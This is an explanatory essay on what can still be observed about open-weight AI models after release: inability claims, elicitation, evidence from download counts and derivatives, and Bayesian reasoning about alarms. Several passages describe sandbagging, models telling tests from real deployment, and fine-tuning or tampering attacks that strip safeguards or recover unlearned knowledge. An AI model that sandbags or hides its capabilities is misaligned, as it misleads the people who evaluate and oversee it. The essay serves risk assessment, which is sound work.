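# What can still be observed after an AI model's weights are openly released

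## Open weights, inability claims and the signals a developer gives up

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and run if they have the hardware. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input; a large language model has billions of them. Developers often describe such releases as "open source", although most leave out the training data and the training code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts publishing the weights alone as an open release. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models.

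The developer of a hosted, or closed-weight, model keeps the file on servers it controls, and users send their prompts through a website or a programming interface (an API). If the developer claims that the model is safe to publish, it can check the claim against logs of real use. A public file has no such logs, so anyone who wants to know whether the claim still holds has to work from download counts, altered copies, fresh tests and traces of misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in an update that November, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in capability, with the gap shrinking.

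A developer cannot recall model weights once they are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that a developer can still slow a bad model's spread by halting downloads, and can make it obsolete sooner by publishing a safer replacement, but existing copies keep working.

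People also modify those copies. A derivative is a model made from another model's weights by training them further (fine-tuning), merging them with those of other models, attaching a small set of extra weights (an adapter) or compressing them. A quantised copy is a derivative that stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which passes on capability without copying any weights. Many of these models end up on a model hub, a site that hosts model files for download, such as Hugging Face, ModelScope or the Ollama registry. All of this can happen without the original developer's consent or knowledge.

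### The inability claim

A developer who publishes weights needs some argument that the risk is acceptable, and the simplest is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable; nuclear operators and aviation firms already write them. The template is a proof of concept, and Goemans and colleagues say that some of its claims could turn out false for a real system. It is useful here because it lists the assumptions one by one.

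The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. Goemans and colleagues split it into a claim about conventional attacks, which experts understand well enough to list in advance, and a claim about novel attacks, which by definition nobody can list. For conventional attacks they write down risk models, each combining a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In their worked example, a person with no technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, and the claim is that the model cannot lift this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Developers should examine at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities, because a model that is no help with these is unlikely to be much help with harder ones.

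Nobody can test that claim directly, because doing so would mean letting amateurs attack a power grid. Evaluators instead use proxy tasks, which they can run safely and on which success should go together with success at the real thing. The template has one set of tasks for discovering vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them. Both consist of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a target system to find a hidden string. Evaluators set a pass mark for each set, ideally by measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search. They then run the model on the tasks, alone or with people working alongside it, and scores below the pass mark support the claim.

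An inability argument is only as good as the tasks and volunteers that stand in for real attacks and attackers. Goemans and colleagues point out that commercial pressure gives evaluators a reason to choose tasks that the model does badly on, and that volunteers in an experiment may lack the motives and constraints of real attackers. They concede that a shortage of good data from such experiments makes an inability case less credible.

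A low score also means little if the evaluators did not try very hard at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capability. Elicitation includes better prompts, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model act in several steps (scaffolding) and further training on examples of the task. Goemans and colleagues say that evaluators should ideally stop only when no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. They distinguish a lack of effort by evaluators from sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. In 2024 they thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. That is less reassuring now, because *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A model needs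 this ability to sandbag, though having it does not mean that the model is sandbagging.

### How the claim can fail while the weights stay the same

The weights of a published model are a fixed file. The inability claim also depends on things outside the file, and those move.

The standard of "no known approach" covers only approaches known on the day of the test, and elicitation methods keep improving. A better scaffold or training recipe that appears six months later also works on the old weights. Casper and colleagues use "capability overhang" for what a model could do beyond its advertised performance, and they cite work in which training on a few examples, combined with iterative reasoning, raised performance well above the advertised level. Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep up by watching public leaderboards and code repositories for enhancements to similar models,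 but they note that some people who find improvements have reasons to keep quiet about them.

Attackers may also have better material than the evaluators had. A state might own a private database of software vulnerabilities, and fine-tuning on it could bring out abilities that the evaluators' fine-tuning missed. Sometimes fine-tuning is unnecessary. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues took a language model that lacked knowledge of biological threats and gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers to the test questions. The model could then answer them effectively, even though the knowledge was not in its weights.

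In both cases the claim was false, or at least too broad, on the day of release, and nobody had noticed. A sound claim can also become unsound later, if a new type of attack appears that no risk model covered or if defences fall behind. Tse and colleagues count a society's ability to absorb harm among the factors that set a risk threshold, so the same capability can be above or below the threshold depending on when and where the model is released.

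The safety case template has the developer monitor for novel attacks, revise the safety case when something turns up, and keep an emergency procedure for taking the system offline quickly. That procedure no longer works once the weights are openly released. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight and more future-proof risk modelling. They also warn that monitoring may be too slow to catch harm from downstream use. Their main remedy for unforeseen improvements is to set the threshold for dangerous capabilities low enough that a moderate gain after release stays harmless. Tse and colleagues likewise want lower capability thresholds for open releases than for hosted ones. That seems right, but the size of the margin is a matter of judgement. Goemans and colleagues chose qualitative risk thresholds because they did not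 believe anyone could yet evaluate quantitative ones reliably.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

The template defines an inability claim as a claim that the system is not capable of something "even absent any safeguards". Goemans and colleagues contrast this with a control argument, that the system cannot do the thing given the safeguards around it, and a trustworthiness argument, that it could do the thing but consistently behaves well.

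If a model declines to write working attack code and a tester records the refusal as a failed task, the tester has learned what the model will not do under those conditions but very little about what it cannot do. The developer of a hosted model can tolerate some of this confusion because it controls the filters, the accounts and the model itself, and may be able to make a decent control argument instead. The developer of an open-weight model cannot fall back on that argument, because users can switch off any filter that runs outside the model and train away the refusals inside it.

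Attackers can cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Developers of tamper-resistant training methods often report that their models withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. By Casper and colleagues' reading of the literature, when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps (a step is one update of the weights, usually on a batch of examples). An attacker might need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to defeat even a defence that survived thousands of steps. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the safety gap, the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, widens as models get larger. They conclude that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning.

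Few developers have published evidence of that sort. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of the ten language-model families released in 2025 that were most downloaded on Hugging Face, taking one per developer. Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, under hostile fine-tuning before release. Casper and colleagues note that the others may have run such tests without reporting them. But an outsider checking a claim that one of those nine developers' models cannot do something would have found no evidence from hostile fine-tuning in the documentation.

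Filtering dangerous material out of the training data comes closest to making a model truly incapable of dangerous tasks, because it leaves less for an attacker to recover. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. But Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which one implementation of filtering was ineffective, and the textbook experiment shows that even effective filtering can be bypassed. It is also unclear whether filtering can limit capabilities such as hacking, where the dangerous skills overlap heavily with useful ones.

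### What a host can see and do

The developer of a hosted model can read prompts and outputs, check who its customers are, limit how fast they send requests, look for unusual patterns, investigate abuse and close accounts. It can also change the safeguards or the model for everyone at once, or shut the service down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives a similar list and notes that a developer loses each of these abilities for every downloaded copy.

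Besides using the developer's own service or running a private copy, people can buy access to an open-weight model from another company that runs it on its servers. That company then has most of the controls the developer would have if it ran the model itself.

| Lever | Developer hosts the model | Another company hosts the open weights | User runs a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts and outputs | Developer can | Host can; developer learns what the host passes on | Only the user can |
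| Identifying and banning accounts | Developer can | Host can, on its own service | No accounts exist |
| Limiting request rates | Developer can | Host can | Only hardware sets a limit |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Developer can | Host can, if it chooses to | User can switch filters off |
| Patching the model | Developer can, for everyone | Host must install the new version | User must install the new version |
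| Withdrawing the model | Developer can | Host can stop its own service | Nobody else can |

It is unclear how much of the host's information reaches the developer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops held in 2025 with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It reports that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors the use, or hears about it from customers, and then shares what it learned. Deployers may not share this information because activity logs can contain personal data that they cannot legally pass on without consent, and because they promise their business customers privacy. Workshop participants also complained that nobody has much incentive to report incidents.

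The NIST report says little about open weights. It lists the downstream effects of open-weight models as a barrier to monitoring and quotes a workshop participant who called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". This is practitioners' opinion recorded in staff notes, and nobody in the exercise measured how much harder monitoring becomes. Casper and colleagues make a stronger claim, that developers generally cannot monitor open-weight models centrally because use does not pass through a shared access point. The NIST report also leaves out the adoption and diffusion of models to concentrate on the AI system itself. That boundary is reasonable for a hosted product, but for open weights it excludes a good part of what can still be observed.

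Even a provider that hosts its model sees little of what people eventually do with the outputs, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, and its logs do not establish what a user intended. An open-weight developer can also observe some hosted use before the irreversible step of releasing the weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then more widely and through an API, and only after that as downloadable weights. A developer that keeps its API running after the release can still see that traffic and try to infer from it how people misuse the downloaded copies. The inference is unreliable, because a careful attacker has every reason to prefer a copy that nobody logs.

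### What remains visible

An indicator here is something measurable after release that should change if an assumption behind the inability claim has failed. Tse and colleagues mention a few sources, including publicly hosted derivatives and shared warnings about incidents, but say these do not close the visibility gap. The indicators still available after release fall into four groups, which bear on different parts of the argument.

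Spread covers downloads and the derivatives that uploaders declare on model hubs. It doesn't directly measure capability, but it helps indicate how many people could find a better way to use the model and how far a withdrawal could still limit access to it.

Modification covers undeclared derivatives, distilled copies and versions with the safety training removed. A working version of this last kind on a hub nearly refutes a claim that rests on refusals. A true inability claim should still hold, because it was always about the model without safeguards.

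Evidence about capability includes repeated tests of the same weights with newer methods, user reports and public leaderboards. This evidence is the most direct check on the inability claim because it can show that the original evaluators missed something, but it depends on somebody choosing to run the test and publish the result.

Evidence of use comes from exposed servers, traffic through hosting companies and documented cases of misuse. It shows what people did with a model, and can reveal threat actors and methods that the risk models may have left out. It is also the hardest evidence to gather, because a copy on a private machine need not send logs to anyone. An absence of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that nothing has happened.

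## What an alarm or a silence can show about an inability claim

How much an absence of reports is worth depends on how hard people looked and what tools they had. Take one published model with weights w. The file stays fixed while elicitation methods improve. Write M(t) for the set of methods available at time t, and s(w, m) for the model's score on some dangerous task when someone applies method m. The capability that people can reach at time t is the best score over all those methods:

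*C(w, t) = the maximum of s(w, m) over every method m in M(t)*

People add methods to M(t) and rarely lose them, so the set grows and the maximum over it cannot fall. If someone got a model to solve a hacking challenge in March, the model can still solve it in December. The danger can still fall if defenders patch the software the model could attack, but the model's score on the old task stays the same.

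The formula needs a limit on effort. With unlimited computing power, a person could train the weights into a completely different model, and C(w, t) would equal the best that anyone can build. A usable inability claim therefore names an actor and a budget. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for the amount of post-training work that a motivated bad actor would do, but concedes that there is no clear point at which to stop, because some further improvement is always possible. Tse and colleagues sort actors into four tiers, from ordinary users who run published jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) to groups with data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's own team. But a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and re-release it, and then an ordinary user only has to download the result. So the budget in the claim has to be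 that of the best-equipped actor who might share their work, which can be far larger than the eventual user's own.

### Scores as lower bounds

An evaluator tries only a handful of the methods in M(t), so the score is at most C(w, t) and may be far below it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends that developers publish each capability result as a lower bound and disclose how they elicited it. For open weights, it also recommends testing elicitation before release, because developers have no control afterwards. *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation method as a claim about one test configuration. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation made a much larger difference on certain multi-step tasks than changing the model version.

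*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the shortfall can be. The researchers used eight unlearning methods, which train a model to lose particular knowledge, to suppress hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters. One method, representation rerouting, cut accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised it to 28%, while the best of six attacks that altered the model's weights or internal activations raised it to 66%. An evaluator who had tried only prompts would have underestimated the accuracy the model could reach by almost 40 percentage points.

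The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 unlearned models. That number fell to 60 when the UK AI Security Institute added its own private attacks. Tse and colleagues say that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour, but this overstates the result. On the other five models, a prompt-based attack extracted more than fine-tuning did, so the tampering score is also a lower bound, though usually a much higher one than prompting gives.

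The experiment used versions of a single small model, which had the knowledge before unlearning. It is good evidence that attackers can recover a suppressed capability, but a poor guide to capabilities the model never had. Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked, which is mildly reassuring. If attacks tend to succeed and fail together, testing a varied handful gives some indication of how well untried attacks would work.

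Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that observation can show that a computer system is insecure but can never show that an arbitrary system is secure. Likewise, one verified success above the threshold and within the stated budget refutes an inability claim, while a failed attempt supports it only to the extent of what was tried.

For a result to count as verified, someone else has to reproduce it on the published weights, over enough runs to rule out luck, and check that it came from the model and not from its tools, for instance a scaffold that calls a stronger model. Test questions may also have leaked into the training data, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that such overlap can inflate benchmark results. Checking for it requires information about the training data, which few open-weight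 developers publish.

### What a silent year is worth

Most alarms are unverified when they first appear, such as a boast on a forum, a surprising leaderboard score, or a derivative model that its uploader advertises for hacking. An observer can use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, to work out how much such an alarm, or a year without one, should change their confidence in an inability claim. Goemans and colleagues treat the claims in their safety case template as either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities as a topic for later research. The numbers in the example below are invented.

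Imagine 1,000 published models, each with an inability claim, and suppose that 100 of the claims are false. That is a prior probability of 10%. The detection probability, meaning the chance that a false claim produces a visible sign within the year, is 30%. The false-alarm rate, the chance that a true claim produces such a sign anyway, is 5%. After a year:

- Of the 100 models with false claims, 30 have set off an alarm and 70 have not.
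- Of the 900 models with true claims, 45 have set off an alarm and 855 have not.

So no alarm has gone off for 925 models, and 70 of them have false claims. The probability that a claim is false after silence is 70/925, or about 7.6%. Alarms have gone off for 75 models, and 30 of those have false claims, so the probability after an alarm is 30/75, or 40%. Written with probabilities instead of counts, the calculation for silence is (0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95).

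A year without an alarm lowers the probability that the claim is false only from 10% to 7.6%. An alarm raises it from 10% to 40%. The claim is still more likely to be true than false, so the sensible response is to test the model before announcing that it is dangerous. Verification makes an alarm decisive because, if a true claim would produce the alarm only once in 1,000 cases, as might hold for a carefully reproduced result, the probability that the claim is false rises to 97%.

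Changing only the detection probability gives the following.

| Detection probability | Chance the claim is false after a silent year | Chance the claim is false after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |

At 5% detection, neither an alarm nor silence is evidence about the claim, because a false claim is no more likely than a true one to set off an alarm. A well-logged hosted service might reach 90% detection. Only 10 of the 865 models without an alarm would then have false claims, or 1.2%. At 30% detection, an observer would need more than seven years in a row without an alarm to reach the same 1.2%. That assumes each year's search is independent of the last, which is doubtful because the same people tend to look in the same places.

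Detecting a capability in a downloaded model takes three steps. Someone has to find the method that brings out the capability, their use of it has to leave a trace outside their own machine, and another person has to recognise and report the trace. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 75% and 50% (also invented figures), the detection probability is their product, 30%. For a criminal group that works offline and keeps its methods secret, the second figure would be close to zero.

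Silence is even weaker evidence when methods are improving, because a claim that was true in January may be false by December. Suppose that each year there is a 3% chance that a new method pushes a model over the threshold when the claim about it had been true. A year of silence lowers the probability that the claim is false from 10% to 7.6%, but the possibility of a new method raises it back to just over 10%, so the observer is no more confident in the claim than at the start.

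### Testing a sample of derivatives

Researchers can also test derivatives directly instead of waiting for alarms. Suppose a team draws 300 of a model's public derivatives at random from a hub, tests each for a dangerous capability, and finds that none passes. If a share p of the hub's public derivatives could pass, the chance of drawing 300 that cannot is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/300. At 95% confidence, up to about 1% of the hub's public derivatives could still pass.

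Medical researchers know this as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that, for samples of more than 30, if none of n patients suffers a side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. The guide also tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. Less thorough detection raises the limit, so if the team's test catches only half of the derivatives that would pass under better elicitation, the limit doubles to 2%.

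On a hub with 20,000 derivatives of the model (another invented figure), a bound of 1% allows up to 200 dangerous ones. The share is also the wrong thing to measure, because the harm depends on the most capable derivative and hardly at all on the average one. Someone who wants to attack a power company will look for the most capable one, and an uploader who advertises what it is good at makes it easy to find. Everyone else who wants it can copy it too. If exactly one of the 20,000 were dangerous, a random sample of 300 would include it 1.5% of the time.

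A team can improve its odds of finding the capability by drawing more of its sample from derivatives trained on security or biology data. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If only 60 of the 300 derivatives were built for security work and none of them shows the capability, the upper bound for that subgroup is 3/60, or 5%.

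A sample drawn from the hub excludes private derivatives. *Missing data as data* illustrates the problem with burglary. If 99% of a population report no burglaries, burglary is at least rare, but the same report from 10% of the population is much weaker evidence. Nobody knows what percentage of derivatives the hub holds, and the missing ones are not a random subset, because attackers have good reason not to upload their tools.

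A million downloads without a reported harm do not show that harm occurs in at most three cases per million, because nobody followed up the people who downloaded the model. That bound comes from the rule of three, which counts only patients whom researchers studied. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance emphasises this rule and advises against estimating how common a side effect is from the rate of spontaneous reports.

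Even 300 tests are a lot of work. Casper and colleagues list the evaluation of thousands of models as an unsolved problem. Architectures differ, new uploads keep arriving, and fine-tuning every model before testing it takes a lot of computing power. A team with a fixed budget has to choose between many shallow tests and a few deep ones. Since the harm depends on the most capable derivative, a few deep tests on likely candidates will usually be the better choice, even though they give no bound on the population.

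### "Cannot do it" and "adds little"

The argument so far has been about the absolute claim that the model cannot do X. Developers also defend releases with the marginal claim that the model adds little to what people can already get. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extra risk to society from open models, relative to existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. A language model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen could fail an absolute test, but its marginal risk may still be small if the same information is on Wikipedia.

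Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone assessing the added risk of open models to name the threat and likely attackers, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, give evidence of what open models add, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state their assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these requirements and found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete study may still be correct, but is not enough on its own to show an added risk.

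In their two worked cases, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. Attackers already had tools for finding vulnerabilities, and defenders could use AI as well. For sexual images, people could fine-tune open image models to depict specific individuals, and non-experts could then use the result. The low rating for cyber dates from February 2024 and assumes that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence, so applying it to a newer model requires checking that assumption again.

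The two kinds of claim call for different evidence.

| Observation after release | Absolute claim ("cannot do X") | Marginal claim ("adds little") |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success at X | Refutes it | Counts against it only if other available tools do worse at the same cost |
| Serious attempt at X fails | Supports it as far as the effort went | Supports it, more so if other tools succeed |
| Documented misuse | Refutes it if the model supplied the missing skill | Depends on whether the offender had an equally good alternative |
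| Cheaper or easier ways to run the model | Can undermine it if the claim assumes a budget | Can undermine it if the model becomes the easiest option |
| Another developer publishes a stronger open model | No bearing | Strengthens it |
| A hosted rival withdraws its model or tightens its filters | No bearing | Weakens it |

The last two rows describe events in which nobody modifies the model. A marginal claim can suddenly become true or false because of what a competitor does, so anyone monitoring it has to follow the rest of the market as well as the model.

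This dependence has a known flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice with web search succeeds at some attack 2% of the time, and that five developers successively publish models that each add two percentage points. Each release adds little compared with the one before it, but after the fifth, the novice succeeds 12% of the time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises without anyone detecting it. Publishing weights makes it worse because a provider can withdraw a hosted baseline model, but nobody can withdraw an open one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects justifying an open release by comparing it with earlier open releases.

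One remedy is a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which of these they mean. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, objects that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. That concern is valid, but *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), warns that companies that compare themselves with rivals may wrongly conclude that they can relax their own safeguards without increasing the total risk. Harms from bad health advice, for example, are likely to grow with the number of users.

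*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks adds far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. A developer who reported the added risk in absolute terms, against both a fixed baseline and a current one, would remove most of the ambiguity with little extra work.

### Anyone can run the test again

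Still, the weights are fixed and public, so anyone can repeat or extend a test, including people the developer would never have invited. The provider of a hosted model may update it without documentation, and *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) points out that nobody can then replicate earlier findings independently. Kapoor and colleagues make the same complaint about providers that regularly retire models. With open weights, teams can build on each other's results. If one team reaches 20% on a task in spring and another reaches 35% in autumn, 35% becomes the new lower bound on the model's ability, and a third team can start from there.

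Outsiders can also test the model after fine-tuning it to remove its refusals, as an attacker would. They can use its full probability distribution over outputs to see how close it came to a right answer it did not give. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if users can compute that distribution.

This reply is enough to dismiss the objection that someone may have a better method, which no test could refute and which applies equally to weak and strong models. A low probability of detection is a better reason to worry, and outside testing can raise it. In the invented example, doubling that probability from 30% to 60% would cut the doubt left after a year without an alarm from 7.6% to 4.5%. Tse and colleagues suggest that collective testing could justify higher capability thresholds for open models over time.

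For that to work, testers would have to publish their failures along with the budget and methods they used. If a team tries hard for three months, fails and publishes nothing, the public can't distinguish it from a team that never started. Kapoor and colleagues caution that open weights make scrutiny possible but don't guarantee it, and how often people return to old weights is an empirical question. Not everyone can test the largest models, since Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

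A tester who publishes a working method refutes the inability claim but also gives the method to everyone who has a copy of the weights. This is a good reason to leave out details, but the more the tester omits, the harder it is for anyone else to verify the result.

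## Download counts and declared derivatives on model hubs

Model hubs publish a model's download count and the derivatives that uploaders declare, both of which measure how far the model has spread. Anyone can collect these figures daily with almost no effort, but they are easy to misread.

### What the counter counts

Hugging Face, the largest hub, measures downloads by counting requests to its servers. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, each model's repository (the folder that holds the model) contains one or more "query files", and each request for a query file adds one to the total. By default the query file is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's architecture. The weights are in separate, much larger files, often dozens of them, so counting requests for each one would count a single download dozens of times.

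Reading only the short text file, without downloading the weights, still counts as a download. So does a HEAD request, which returns details such as a file's size but none of its contents.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) takes its download numbers from Hugging Face's counter and cites Hugging Face's documentation, so Hugging Face's rule applies to its data. But the report defines a download as any request to the endpoint that serves model files, including requests from scripts. Under that definition, fetching a model with 30 weight files and a configuration file would count as at least 31 downloads, while Hugging Face's rule counts one. The report's definition is best read as a loose paraphrase of the rule.

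Exceptions to the rule can make the count too high or too low. Hugging Face counts every file in the GGUF format, which people use to run compressed models on ordinary computers. Someone who copies a whole repository containing ten compressed versions therefore registers ten downloads, though most people take a single file. In a forum thread titled *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, an uploader complained that downloads of their weights did not register, while requests for a dummy configuration file unrelated to the model did.

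The model counter doesn't filter out repeat visitors either. For datasets, Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* describes a correction that merges all requests from one internet address within five minutes. Its *Publisher Analytics* shows that the daily model figures organisations can export have no such correction. Organisations on the Enterprise Plus plan can buy an add-on that gives them anonymised logs of individual requests for their own models. These are the closest an open-weight developer gets to a hosted service's logs, but they cover only downloads.

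All-time totals can also fall. In another forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user who checks popular models daily reported that the total for Qwen3.5-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million between 8 and 13 June 2026. The total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another Chinese developer, dropped by about 10%. Hugging Face staff replied that this was a known issue and a team was working on it. Lambert and Brand estimate recent downloads by subtracting one total from a later one, so any such error in the months they studied would have carried over into their results.

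### Machines, caches and other hubs

Software teams run automatic tests whenever someone changes their code, and a test that needs a language model may download one every time. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, a program for serving models, whose automatic tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a tiny model that hardly anyone uses. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, add to the traffic. Hugging Face reports tens of millions of requests from them so far, including searches and uploads as well as downloads.

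The number of downloads can be far higher than the number of people downloading. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). By August 2026, it had counted 2,045 million downloads of Qwen models that year, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. That is about 157 downloads per registered user. The ratio is only a rough guide because people can download most public models without an account, but 2 billion downloads should not be taken to mean hundreds of millions of people.

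Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, could correct for some of this because they had its internal records. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of downloads. Models from before 2023 still had a suspicious number of downloads, which the researchers attribute to outdated software that keeps loading the same files. For many of their analyses, they therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

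Download counts can also understate use. A company can download a model once, store it on its own servers and run it for millions of customers without returning to the hub. Cloud providers do the same when they cache weights. On Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, a reader objected that one download of a very large model by a cloud provider could represent far more use than thousands of hobbyists trying a small one. The reply conceded that downloads were imperfect but called them one of the best metrics available.

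Hugging Face's count also excludes downloads from other hubs. Alibaba announced in August 2026 that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads, about a billion more than Hugging Face had counted for the year. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion council, CCPIT, attributes the difference to platforms such as ModelScope, which Hugging Face doesn't count. But CCPIT describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total, while Fortune (2026) gives it as the total for the past six months. The two figures can't be meaningfully compared until Alibaba clarifies which period its total covers.

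Raw download counts exaggerate the use of small models relative to large ones. Automatic tests inflate the counts of small models most, because they mostly use models that load quickly. Big models, which few people can run at home, are more often downloaded once to serve a large installation, so their counts understate their use. This bias is a problem for anyone monitoring inability claims, since those claims are generally most in doubt for the largest models.

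### The ATOM Report

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 open language models, including every prominent release since ChatGPT. They exclude image generators and models that only classify or index text because, they say, small specialised models can dominate download figures while having little effect on technical progress. Their wider project calls for more American investment in open models, so evidence of a Chinese lead supports their case. They publish the list of models they track, but some of their data came privately from Hugging Face and from OpenRouter, a service that forwards users' requests to companies hosting models.

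The download series combines two sources. Hugging Face supplied historical figures for six leading organisations from November 2023 to 10 July 2025, and since early July 2025 Lambert and Brand have run a program that records every public model's total each day. They cleaned the historical series by treating spikes in a model's daily downloads as errors if they fell outside the middle half of its daily counts by more than 2.5 times the interquartile range, which is the width of that middle half. They did not filter the monthly downloads they added from August 2025.

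By March 2026 the tracked Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. A year earlier, American models had 177 million and Chinese models 97 million. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025, and their lead grew from 23 million downloads at the start of August to 428 million by March.

Almost all of that gap opened after the filtering stopped, so part of it may consist of spikes that the old filter would have removed. However, the same rule applied to both countries from August, and the share of new derivatives built on Chinese models also rose, from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. The Chinese lead is therefore almost certainly real, but its exact size is less certain.

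*The ATOM Report* also contains two download totals that look contradictory. Its three regional figures sum to 2.04 billion (1.15 + 0.723 + 0.163), but Lambert and Brand give "over 3 billion" for all the tracked models over the same period. They don't reconcile the two. The outlier filter may account for some of the difference, if the larger figure is a raw count. Regional comparisons should use 2.04 billion, since only that total breaks down by region. It almost matches Hugging Face's 2,045 million by coincidence, as the Hugging Face figure covers only Qwen and only part of 2026.

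About 75% of the tracked downloads went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and models with 7 to 9 billion took a third of the total. To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand propose a Relative Adoption Metric:

*RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)*

The score is D(m, t), the number of downloads of model m by day t after its release, divided by C₁₀(b, t), the tenth-highest number that leading models in the same size class b had reached by day t. A score above 1 means the model is ahead of the tenth-placed model in its class. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 19 after a week and 20 after 180 days. It looks modest next to dozens of small models in a plain download ranking, so the ratio is a better guide to which large models people have adopted.

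### Qwen leads downloads, DeepSeek leads hosted use

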